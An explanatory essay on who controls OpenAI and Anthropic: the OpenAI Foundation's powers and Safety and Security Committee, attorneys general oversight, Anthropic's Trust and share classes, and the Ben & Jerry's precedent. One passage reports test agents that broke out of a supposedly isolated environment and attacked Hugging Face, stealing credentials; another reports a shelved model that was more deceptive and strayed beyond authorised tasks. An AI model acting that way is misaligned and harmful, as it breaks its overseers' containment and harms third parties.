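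If the investors found the votes to remove three of nine directors for delaying a profitable model, the Foundation could fill the seats the same day with people who would also have delayed it. The investors would have used up their quota and would have to wait a year to try again. Fried and Reiter conclude that the power has "little bite". Not For Private Gain treats the power as a greater concern, because investors could use it against the directors who care most about the mission. The power is nearly useless for taking over the board, but a director who wants to keep her seat might still pay attention to a threat from two thirds of the outside stockholders.

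### The rule on safety decisions

On most questions, the PBC's directors must balance profit against other interests, like the directors of any PBC. But on safety and security, under OpenAI's charter, they "must solely consider the Mission" and may not consider stockholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, benefits all of humanity.

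A director who follows this rule has met her fiduciary duties, and the charter frees her from any liability for following it. If the board delayed a model because of a real safety concern, a stockholder would have no claim over the financial cost, however large her stake, because the directors were not allowed to consider that cost.

The rule's scope is uncertain. The agreements with the attorneys general apply it to everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee does, but OpenAI has not publicly explained what else counts as a safety or security issue. Fried and Reiter expect such issues to arise in many AI projects, which would give directors wide freedom to put the mission before profit. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering other decisions where mission and profit might conflict, such as lobbying.

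It would also be hard to enforce against directors who did think about profit, because most stockholders have no reason to complain. The Foundation does, but it would mostly be suing its own directors.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the PBC's. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models and can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. Under the agreement with the California Department of Justice, a contract between the Foundation and the PBC must give the Committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has published neither that contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the Committee's authority.

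Zico Kolter chairs the Committee. He cannot be a director of the PBC, but he can attend all its board and committee meetings and must receive any information its directors receive.

Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 is the best evidence that the Committee uses its power. He said that it had twice formally asked to delay a model, that it had delayed others by requesting more information before its final review, and that nobody at the company had pushed back. He was describing his own committee, and it isn't publicly known which models he meant or what worried the Committee. The lack of pushback is good for safety, but it means these cases didn't test whether the Committee could stop a release that management was determined to make.

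An incident in July 2026 raised a different problem, because the damage came before any release. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of unreleased models in what it thought was an isolated environment. About 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate, and around 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They stole credentials and copied private code. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". The company took a week to realise that its own models had carried out the attack.

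OpenAI gave the Committee oversight of the investigation. The public does not know whether the Committee had known about the earlier warning signs. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule because of this and other incidents. That rating goes further than the evidence, because staff may have misjudged the danger without considering profit, and the rule binds directors, who may not have known about the danger. But a committee of part-time directors can only halt what it hears about, and the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 had complained that they were not kept informed.

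On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

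It is not clear who made the decision. Management seems most likely, because an executive explained it and the tests were the company's own. The Committee may have asked for the delay, as it did with the two models in Kolter's testimony, or agreed to it. If management acted alone, the episode is evidence that management was cautious, but it is little evidence of whether the Foundation can restrain a less cautious management.

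### What the attorneys general must hear in advance

The California agreement requires the Foundation to give written notice at least 21 days before it consents to any of four changes. Delaware's public summary mentions only "advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance", but Not For Private Gain, citing the full Delaware document, reports the same 21-day requirement for three of the four.

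| Event | Notice | Which attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| A change of control of the PBC | 21 days | California and Delaware |
| A change to the PBC's mission | 21 days | California and Delaware |
| A charter amendment that ends the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors, or materially weakens its Class N stock | 21 days | California and Delaware |
| Moving either headquarters out of California | 21 days | California |
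| A material change to the Committee's authority | In advance, with no set period | California |

The Foundation must also "promptly" send California the contract that gives the Committee its approval right, and any material amendment to it. California could therefore receive an amendment after it has taken effect.

The 21 days start only when the notice is complete, and a notice that leaves out a material fact does not count as filed. The attorney general can hire experts to examine the proposal and charge the Foundation for them. Neither state gets an express veto, but three weeks is long enough to negotiate or ask a court for an order. Disputes over the California agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent.

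The agreement leaves a gap in the Committee's protection because it sets no fixed notice period. The Foundation could give California one day's notice before cutting the Committee's authority. A court might find that such short notice defeated the purpose of requiring it, but a fixed period would have avoided the dispute.

The board does not have to notify the attorneys general before it dismisses a chief executive, appoints a director, or releases a model. If OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive again, as they did in November 2023, the attorneys general might learn of it from the news. They would be more likely to hear about problems that develop slowly, because senior PBC executives must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and Foundation directors twice a year. The PBC must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at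 least once a year, whereas Delaware ordinarily requires only a report to stockholders every two years.

### Who watches the Foundation?

Only the attorneys general have both the authority and a clear duty to hold the Foundation's directors to the mission. In OpenAI's case, the public that Delaware Attorney General Jennings represents is "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). An attorney general can in principle step in if the Foundation appoints, or fails to remove, PBC directors who undermine the mission.

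Inside OpenAI, the Foundation's directors are supposed to supervise the PBC's directors, but they are mostly the same people. At the restructuring, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, all but Kolter, also sat on the PBC's board, which OpenAI said was "to avoid fragmented governance". In July 2026 David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI, joined both boards. Unless someone has left since, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors are also PBC directors.

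If the PBC's board approved a dangerous release for commercial reasons, the Foundation's board would have to consider removing the directors responsible, and most of those voting would be judging their own conduct. Not For Private Gain argues that if directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them is "effectively meaningless". The attorneys general tried to reduce the problem by requiring annual training for anyone who serves on both boards. The PBC's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training.

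They also required that by late October 2026 a second director, besides Kolter, serve only on the Foundation's board. By 9 September the OpenAI Foundation had appointed Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also joined the Committee and attends the PBC's board as a non-voting observer. He advises a US government centre that evaluates AI models, where he is stepping back from all model evaluations and anything to do with OpenAI.

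Christiano's appointment satisfies Delaware's condition, which requires only that two directors not be on the PBC's board. California's condition requires "at least one current NFP director", besides Kolter, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, that means someone who was already a director in October 2025 had to leave the PBC's board, and OpenAI said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only on the Foundation's board. It is not public whether Bonta's office accepts a newcomer instead. Christiano may well be the better choice for the mission, because he knows the technical subject and has no seat on the PBC's board to protect.

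The overlap also affects the chief executive's job security. David Schizer, Musk's expert witness, found that bylaws adopted in October 2025 let the PBC dismiss its chief executive only if two thirds of the directors who are not employees agree, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). There have been eight such directors since July, so six must agree to dismiss Altman, and any three can block his dismissal. The rule would not have prevented his dismissal in 2023, when all three directors from outside the company voted against him. Of the four directors who dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo still has a seat. Inside Philanthropy reports that he also sits on the Committee.

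The Foundation could avoid the two-thirds rule by replacing PBC directors who refused to dismiss the chief executive. On a board of eleven, a simple majority is also six, and most of those votes would have to come from people who sit on the PBC's board.

The Foundation seems to have few people to help it supervise the PBC. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff overseeing the PBC, although it had hired people to make grants. It also had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The California agreement requires the PBC to provide any staff and technology the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if they disagree. So if the Committee lacks staff, the Foundation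 has either not asked for them or not insisted.

The Foundation's wealth also gives it a reason to want the PBC to grow. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring, and nearly all the increase since then comes from the PBC's rising value. It also holds a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price, which pays out if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could bias the Committee towards releasing models quickly. The directors do not receive this money, but people who run a charity usually want it to have more to spend, and the Foundation has committed $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

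### Is the control real?

OpenAI says nothing essential changed. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit" and now also has the money to pursue its mission. The Foundation's legal powers support his claim of control. Besides appointing directors and halting releases, it can veto a sale of the company, a change to the company's mission, and most new kinds of stock that carry votes for directors. Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that a PBC was "a clear and durable vehicle" for companies with aims beyond stockholders' gains.

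Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, calls the result a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. It also says the attorneys general may supervise OpenAI more closely than before, because they now have specific promises to enforce and can ask about them at regular meetings.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of the business was "illusory", because nothing showed that it had ever made the business follow its values. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* had already argued that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. OpenAI did not reply when reporters asked what safeguards would keep the Foundation independent, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

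Weissman's statement was too strong even then, because the nonprofit's directors had tried to impose their judgement in 2023 and lost within five days. Kolter's two delays are another, modest counterexample. But the Foundation gave up a good deal. Under the LLC, the nonprofit managed the whole business and the mission came before profit in every decision. Now the mission comes first only on safety and security. OpenAI had also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from Microsoft's licence, but neither protection survived.

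Another promise survived in a weaker form. In the OpenAI Charter, a policy document separate from the company's legal charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful rival that was close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The attorneys general made the PBC publish the document as the principles for its mission. *Not For Private Gain* points out that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

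Fried and Reiter have the opposite worry from Weissman. They think the Foundation's directors control the PBC as fully as the nonprofit's directors controlled the LLC, and could endanger investors again. The two views are partly compatible, because the current directors have large powers but have shown little sign of wanting to use them against the business. A different board could behave very differently under the same documents, and investors could not vote it out because the directors choose their successors.

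### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, which let it begin the SEC's review without publishing its accounts. It said then that a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that by the end of June the company was considering a delay to 2027 while Altman held out for a $1 trillion valuation. Greg Brockman said on 4 November that the company would probably be ready to list in 2027, according to UA.News' *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*.

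EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that the IPO is now expected in the first half of 2027. In the meantime, OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it had hoped. Nothing suggests that they were objecting to the Foundation. Still, OpenAI needs so much new money that it has to care what investors think, regardless of who elects its directors.

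If OpenAI lists its shares and the present terms survive, new stockholders would not get control of the board. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the Committee's contractual rights will continue after a listing. If they do, OpenAI would probably be a controlled company, which is a listed company where one holder has most of the votes for directors. Stock exchanges exempt controlled companies from some rules, including the requirement for a majority of independent directors. OpenAI would still need that majority under its agreements with the attorneys general, though the PBC's own board decides who counts as independent.

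If OpenAI listed its shares, the power to remove a third of the directors would become even harder to use, because it requires two thirds of the outside votes and many of those would belong to small stockholders who rarely vote. Investors would gain more from disclosure, because a listed company must publish its charter, bylaws and most important contracts, which could include the one that gives the Committee its approval right.

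## Who can hold Anthropic's board to account now?

Anthropic went public before OpenAI, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after it raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders have just enough votes to elect the other three, so public shareholders can elect a director only if the founders agree with them or are divided.

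Investors can still sue over how Anthropic's directors balance competing interests. The company's stock market listing cut the stake they need to sue from about $30 billion to $2 million, but such claims remain hard to win.

### How the Trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are allowed to put safety ahead of profit, but Delaware law gives people who care mainly about safety no way to force them to. Anthropic created the Trust to fill this gap. The company explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted its directors to have the accountability and incentives to balance stockholders' interests against its public purpose at "key junctures".

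The Trust is a Delaware purpose trust. An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can sue a trustee for misusing it. A purpose trust serves an aim, so someone else needs the right to enforce it. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the Trust, explained who has that right in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The company can enforce the trust agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. Anthropic did not set the Trust up as a charity, so state attorneys general seem to have no role comparable to their supervision of OpenAI's Foundation.

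The Trust has up to five trustees. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, much as the directors of OpenAI's Foundation do. In September 2026, the trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the national security expert Richard Fontaine, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The Trust has sometimes been slow to fill vacancies. A commenter on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* complained in 2024 that the Trust had not replaced two trustees who left in December and April, or filled an empty seat on Anthropic's board. The trustee who left in April was Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation.

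The Trust's power comes from a single share of Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's directors. The forum writer loops (2026) worked out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* who held those seats in early October. The Trust had chosen Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

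Anthropic must also notify the Trust before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. The notice presumably exists so that the trustees can ask their directors to intervene. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions, but it seems able to do so only indirectly. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic, in its listing documents, denies that the trustees have any authority over strategy or daily management. The Trust can also ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, according to thesythesis.ai's *The Filing* (2026).

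### Could the Trust remove the chief executive?

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers wanted to know who could hold Anthropic's board to account. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told everyone who asked that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the Trust "could not remove the CEO or President", or any other employee. NDTV Profit notes that the Trust's powers, as Anthropic described them in its prospectus three years later, still did not include dismissing the chief executive.

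The spokesperson's answer was accurate but left out an indirect route. The trustees could elect four directors who doubted Dario Amodei's leadership, and those four, a majority of the board, could dismiss him. If they refused, the trustees could replace them. The trustees could not order directors to dismiss him, because directors elected by the Trust owe the same duties to the company and its stockholders as the other three. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, said in 2023 that she thought a crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic.

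The empty seat made this less likely in 2026. From May, the board consisted of the Trust's three directors and three others: Amodei, his sister Daniela, who chairs the board, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter in force before the listing, Amodei, as chief executive, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. He could not have broken a tie over his own dismissal, but a tied vote would have failed to remove him anyway.

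### Five classes of stock

In September 2026 Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve a plan, modelled on the software company Palantir's, that would give the founders majority voting power (CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO* gives the terms). The founders needed special stock because they had sold so much of the company to pay for computing power. Amodei owned only about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

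The company listed with five classes of common stock, only one of which it sold to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
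| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | The election and removal of four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few special matters | No |

In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) traces parts of the structure to other companies, including The New York Times, where a family trust elects most of the directors. Anthropic said the structure as a whole had no direct precedent among public companies.

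The founders hold their special share through a company called Founder LLC. The share's weight adjusts at each vote so that it always has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many Class A shares Anthropic sells. The seven founders, including Amodei, each have one vote on how to use it, and the majority decides. Any four of them can therefore control the outcome of a general stockholder vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* observes, although a few decisions need more than four.

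Public investors decide a board election only when the founders have no majority position. The Class F votes then generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, three founders might support a candidate while three oppose her and one abstains. If Class A holders back her by 60% to 40%, the founders' votes also split 60–40, and she wins.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder as also owning between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares. The founders can vote these shares however they like, so outsiders do not control all of the 49.9% of votes that belong to Class A.

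Founders can lose their place in Founder LLC by leaving Anthropic, selling too many shares or giving cause for removal. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share for nothing. The Trust would then keep its seats and Class A holders would elect the other three directors, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes these terms from the final prospectus. Until then, public investors must accept the power of both the Trust and Founder LLC.

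### Exemptions, committees and terms

Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because the Trust can elect a majority of its board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The rule usually covers companies with a dominant owner, but the Trust owns almost nothing. Anthropic planned to use one of the exemptions for controlled companies, which allows people who are not independent to sit on its nominating and corporate governance committee. Such committees usually propose candidates for the board. Anthropic said that most of its directors and all members of its audit and pay committees were independent.

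According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), Anthropic's directors will later move to three-year terms, and the board has a safety and risk committee. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, this committee belongs to Anthropic's own board, where the Trust can replace a majority of the directors.

Three-year terms would make the board harder to change. Delaware companies with such terms normally elect about a third of their directors each year, and the rest are hard to remove early. If the founders' share had lapsed by then, public investors who won every vote would still need two annual meetings to replace two of the three directors they elect.

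### Did the failsafe survive?

Before the listing, a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust or end its powers without the trustees' consent. Morley, Berger and Simmerman included this failsafe to protect stockholders from trustees who used their position badly. The required majority was to rise over time, partly because Anthropic would learn from experience how well the Trust worked, and partly because they thought a firm commitment would matter more as the company's technology became more powerful. They called the Trust a "modest experiment", and an experiment needs a way to end it if it fails. They were defending their own design, and two of them practise at Wilson Sonsini, a law firm advising Anthropic on the listing, according to the company's *Form S-1* (2026).

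Zach Stein-Perlman, who monitors AI companies' safety practices, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Anthropic had said that a supermajority of stockholders could override the trustees, but not how large the supermajority had to be. Stein-Perlman thought this failsafe might leave the Trust powerless, because if a few large investors held enough votes, the trustees would have to keep them happy. He also did not know what stockholders' ability to "enforce" the Trust meant, and worried that it was a second way to disable the Trust.

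Under Anthropic's certificate of incorporation before November 2025, one way to change the Trust required 75% of the voting power, excluding non-voting preferred stock and the Trust's own shares, according to an automated fact check by Longterm Wiki (2026). Another depended on majorities of the founders' and preferred stock. Later reports put the threshold at 85%. Outsiders still did not know how many votes each investor had, so they could not tell how few investors could change the Trust. The enforcement clause looks less worrying, because a trust without beneficiaries needs someone who can sue the trustees, and the clause presumably applies only when the trustees break the trust's terms.

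By October 2026 the certificate gave stockholders no power to override the Trust. Class T stock could become ordinary stock only with the Trust's consent. loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A voting agreement, also unpublished, might restrict whom the Trust could appoint.

Some form of override of the Trust survived the listing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concluded from a close reading of the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees would use their Class E votes, which depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Libnanews, working from the final prospectus, likewise reports that the Class T share has its own conditions for amendment. It is less clear whether the 85% threshold still applies and which votes count towards it.

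If it does apply, and the vote works like any general stockholder vote, the founders' Class F share would have 50.1% of the votes and Class A would have 49.9%. The founders could then block any vote to end the Trust, because even a unanimous Class A would be 35.1 percentage points short. To end the Trust themselves, the founders would need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes.

If the Class F share did not count, the threshold would be 85% of Class A, and the founders might still block the change with their own shares. Amodei's stake was about 2% and each of the other six founders holds almost as much, so the seven own roughly 14% of the company. Google, Amazon and other holders of Class N have no vote. If Class N made up a tenth of the company, the founders would have nearly 16% of the remaining votes, just enough to stop the change. Even if the founders did not block it,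 small investors who never vote could keep the votes in favor below 85%.

Neither calculation fits thezvi's conclusion well. In a general vote, the founders' 50.1% is far below 85%, so they and the employees could overrule the Trust only if they also held about 70% of Class A. More likely, the threshold is now lower for them or Class E has a large share of the votes on this question. The founders and employees could then end the Trust's powers without asking public investors.

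By all these counts, public investors have much less power over the Trust than private investors seemed to have before. In June, before the founders' share existed, Fortune (2026) reported that Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter thought Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's because a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. But the founders now have the most important votes, and two of them sit on the board that the Trust is supposed to keep to its mission. Stein-Perlman's fear that outside investors would abolish the Trust has become less plausible, though a trustee who wanted to resist the founders would have more reason to worry.

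### What the prospectus tells investors

Anthropic disclosed all of this to buyers in its filing. It warned that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and reduce the value of Class A stock, and that it might delay or abandon business opportunities for its public benefit purpose. It also warned that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders might differ from those of other stockholders, and that Class A holders could not change the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote". An unwanted takeover would also be harder.

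Anthropic gave examples of business it had turned down. It had limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and had chosen not to build image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety.

thezvi was not convinced that investors had much to fear, and thought that Anthropic was playing down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to pay for safety. A prospectus is a poor guide to how much profit a company would really give up. Its lawyers want to list every risk that a disappointed investor might later sue over, while its managers want people to buy the shares. Still, the warnings have a legal effect. An investor who loses money because Anthropic delays a model will find it hard to argue that the company concealed this possibility.

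### The dropped promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage risks as its models become more capable. The Trust exists to influence decisions of this kind. The revision removed an earlier commitment to pause development unilaterally if the company did not have adequate safety measures. On thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic's position by the time of the listing was that any slowdown had to happen across the industry.

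There is no public evidence that the Trust supported the change or tried to stop it. Earlier versions of the policy required the board to consult the Trust before approving amendments, so the trustees probably knew about it. But this requirement did not let the Trust block amendments, and its appointees did not become a majority of the board until 14 April, when Narasimhan joined, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston established from the company's announcement. Kreps left in May, so the Trust's appointees had a majority for a few weeks. They could have tried to restore the commitment in that time, but nobody has said that they did.

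The trustees may have agreed with the decision. A company that pauses alone might lose its lead to less careful rivals, and trustees who care about humanity's long-term benefit could find that argument persuasive. Or they may have objected in private and failed. Outsiders cannot tell which happened because the Trust does not have to publish anything.

The people the Trust has chosen may also explain its silence. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan have run or managed large companies, and none of them is known for work on AI safety. thezvi described the Trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. itbb argues in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* that neither Anthropic's scaling policy nor the Trust is now set up to hold a pause. On that view, a pause has to follow a rule the company accepted in advance. Trustees could have checked the directors' conduct against the old commitment and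 removed those who broke it. Without that commitment, they have to judge each release themselves, using whatever the company tells them.

The dropped commitment was also one of the main complaints in a statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released on 18 November, the day before the shares began trading. The statement said "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using its reputation for safety to win trust while racing to build AI that can improve itself, and of trying to weaken proposed AI laws in California and New York. The signers included people who want AI development to slow down and others who want it to speed up, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead.

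The economist Oliver Hart's model of "amoral drift" describes directors who adopt harmful policies because they fear that investors will replace them. The model does not fit the February decision well, because Anthropic was still private and investors as a group could not vote out a majority of its board. The pressure seems to have come from competitors, and the Trust was not designed to protect the company from that pressure.

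Anthropic does not seem to have replied directly to the statement. Amodei had answered similar criticism in October, after the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of the company's actions that included the change to the scaling policy. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei responded with his own list, which included Anthropic's support for California's AI safety law, its strict filters on biological research, the delay to Mythos, its refusal to sell to companies based in China and its gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. thezvi accepted that these choices had cost Anthropic a good deal, but thought it had little alternative in several cases.

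## Should investors be able to remove the people who guard the mission?

At OpenAI and Anthropic, people who choose their own successors decide how much profit the company gives up for its mission, either directly or through the directors they appoint. Fried and Reiter call such people mission guardians. They think guardians are risky unless investors have some way to remove them, and that the mission is at risk as well as the investors' money. Their argument has five steps:

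1. The company raises money from people who want a return, but its mission will sometimes require it to give up some of that return.
2. The guardians decide how much to give up, and nobody can remove them for deciding badly.
3. Nobody can reward them for deciding well either, because benefit to humanity cannot be measured as profit can.
4. Guardians may therefore give up too little profit, or give up far too much and set the mission back in doing so.
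5. If a large majority of investors could remove the guardians, the guardians would be less likely to go too far.

Guardians may go too far, but how often they do is a question of fact. Fried and Reiter offer a fair test. If guardians cost investors money but advance the mission, the arrangement may have worked as intended. It has clearly failed only if they harm both investors and the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble".

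By their count, only three companies have ever combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and their main case, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

### Ben & Jerry's and Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote causes such as sustainable farming. By 1999 its stock had lost nearly half its peak value, which attracted buyers. *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (Van den Hoek, 2025) recounts that Cohen and a group of investors offered $38 a share to take the company private. The consumer goods group Unilever outbid them and bought it for $43.60 a share.

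To get the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual eleven-seat board. Unilever filled two seats, one with the chief executive it appointed. Independent directors held the other nine, chose their own successors, and could be removed only if a majority of them asked for it. Unilever kept control of finance and operations. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the brand's integrity, and could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways the board reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand. The agreement included no guidance for conflicts between these responsibilities and no procedure for changing the structure.

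For about 20 years the two sides kept their disputes private. In 2008, for example, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The board objected that this would devastate the local economy and, by the board's account, Unilever dropped the plan.

The dispute that became public was over Israel. Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s, in Israel and in the territories it has occupied since 1967. Campaigners began pressing the board around 2014 to end sales in the territories. On 19 July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022.

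Against the board's wishes, the chief executive had inserted a sentence in the announcement saying that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position. Israeli law forbids companies from refusing customers because of where they are, so Ben & Jerry's probably could not have left the territories and kept selling in the rest of Israel.

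Most of the reaction was against Unilever. More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with or investing in companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of the company's stock. Zinger and some of Unilever's stockholders sued. Unilever quickly lost almost $10 billion of market value. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor whose fund was buying Unilever shares, advised its chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and Jope announced his retirement that September.

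In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories for as long as he liked, under its Hebrew and Arabic names. He therefore no longer needed the licence that the directors had tried to end.

### How the independent directors lost their seats

The directors sued Unilever in July 2022 and settled that December. Unilever agreed to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers and to pay $5 million to human rights groups. Anuradha Mittal, the board's chair, would choose the groups, but Unilever could reject her choices on reasonable grounds. It rejected her first choices, and an arbitrator found the rejection reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of breaking the settlement and blocking their public statements.

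By then Unilever had decided to spin off its ice cream brands, and a new listed company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, took over Ben & Jerry's in December 2025. Magnum changed the bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By late January six of the eight directors had left, and the two who stayed had ties to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

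The directors call this a purge. Unilever says it applied the governance rules lawfully, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). Mittal, who had faced an integrity investigation that autumn, sued Unilever for defamation in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry’s Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026) reports her allegation that Unilever threatened her: if she didn't leave, it would tell the public it was removing her for financial misconduct.

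The former directors also asked the court to stop Magnum from appointing a new board. Magnum replied that the former directors had no right to sue and that only the chief executive, whom the owner appoints, could sue in Ben & Jerry's name. ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026) describes both positions. In March the brand's charitable foundation joined the case because Magnum had stopped funding it.

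On 21 August Judge P. Kevin Castel ruled that neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). He dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that the two claims that survived in full are about missed payments. Part of the dispute over the board also continues, so the court could still rule against Magnum on how it changed the board.

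### Were these guardians too strong or too weak?

Fried and Reiter think the directors had too much power. For more than four years everyone involved treated them as impossible to remove, and in that time the directors badly damaged Unilever and got the opposite of what they wanted in Israel.

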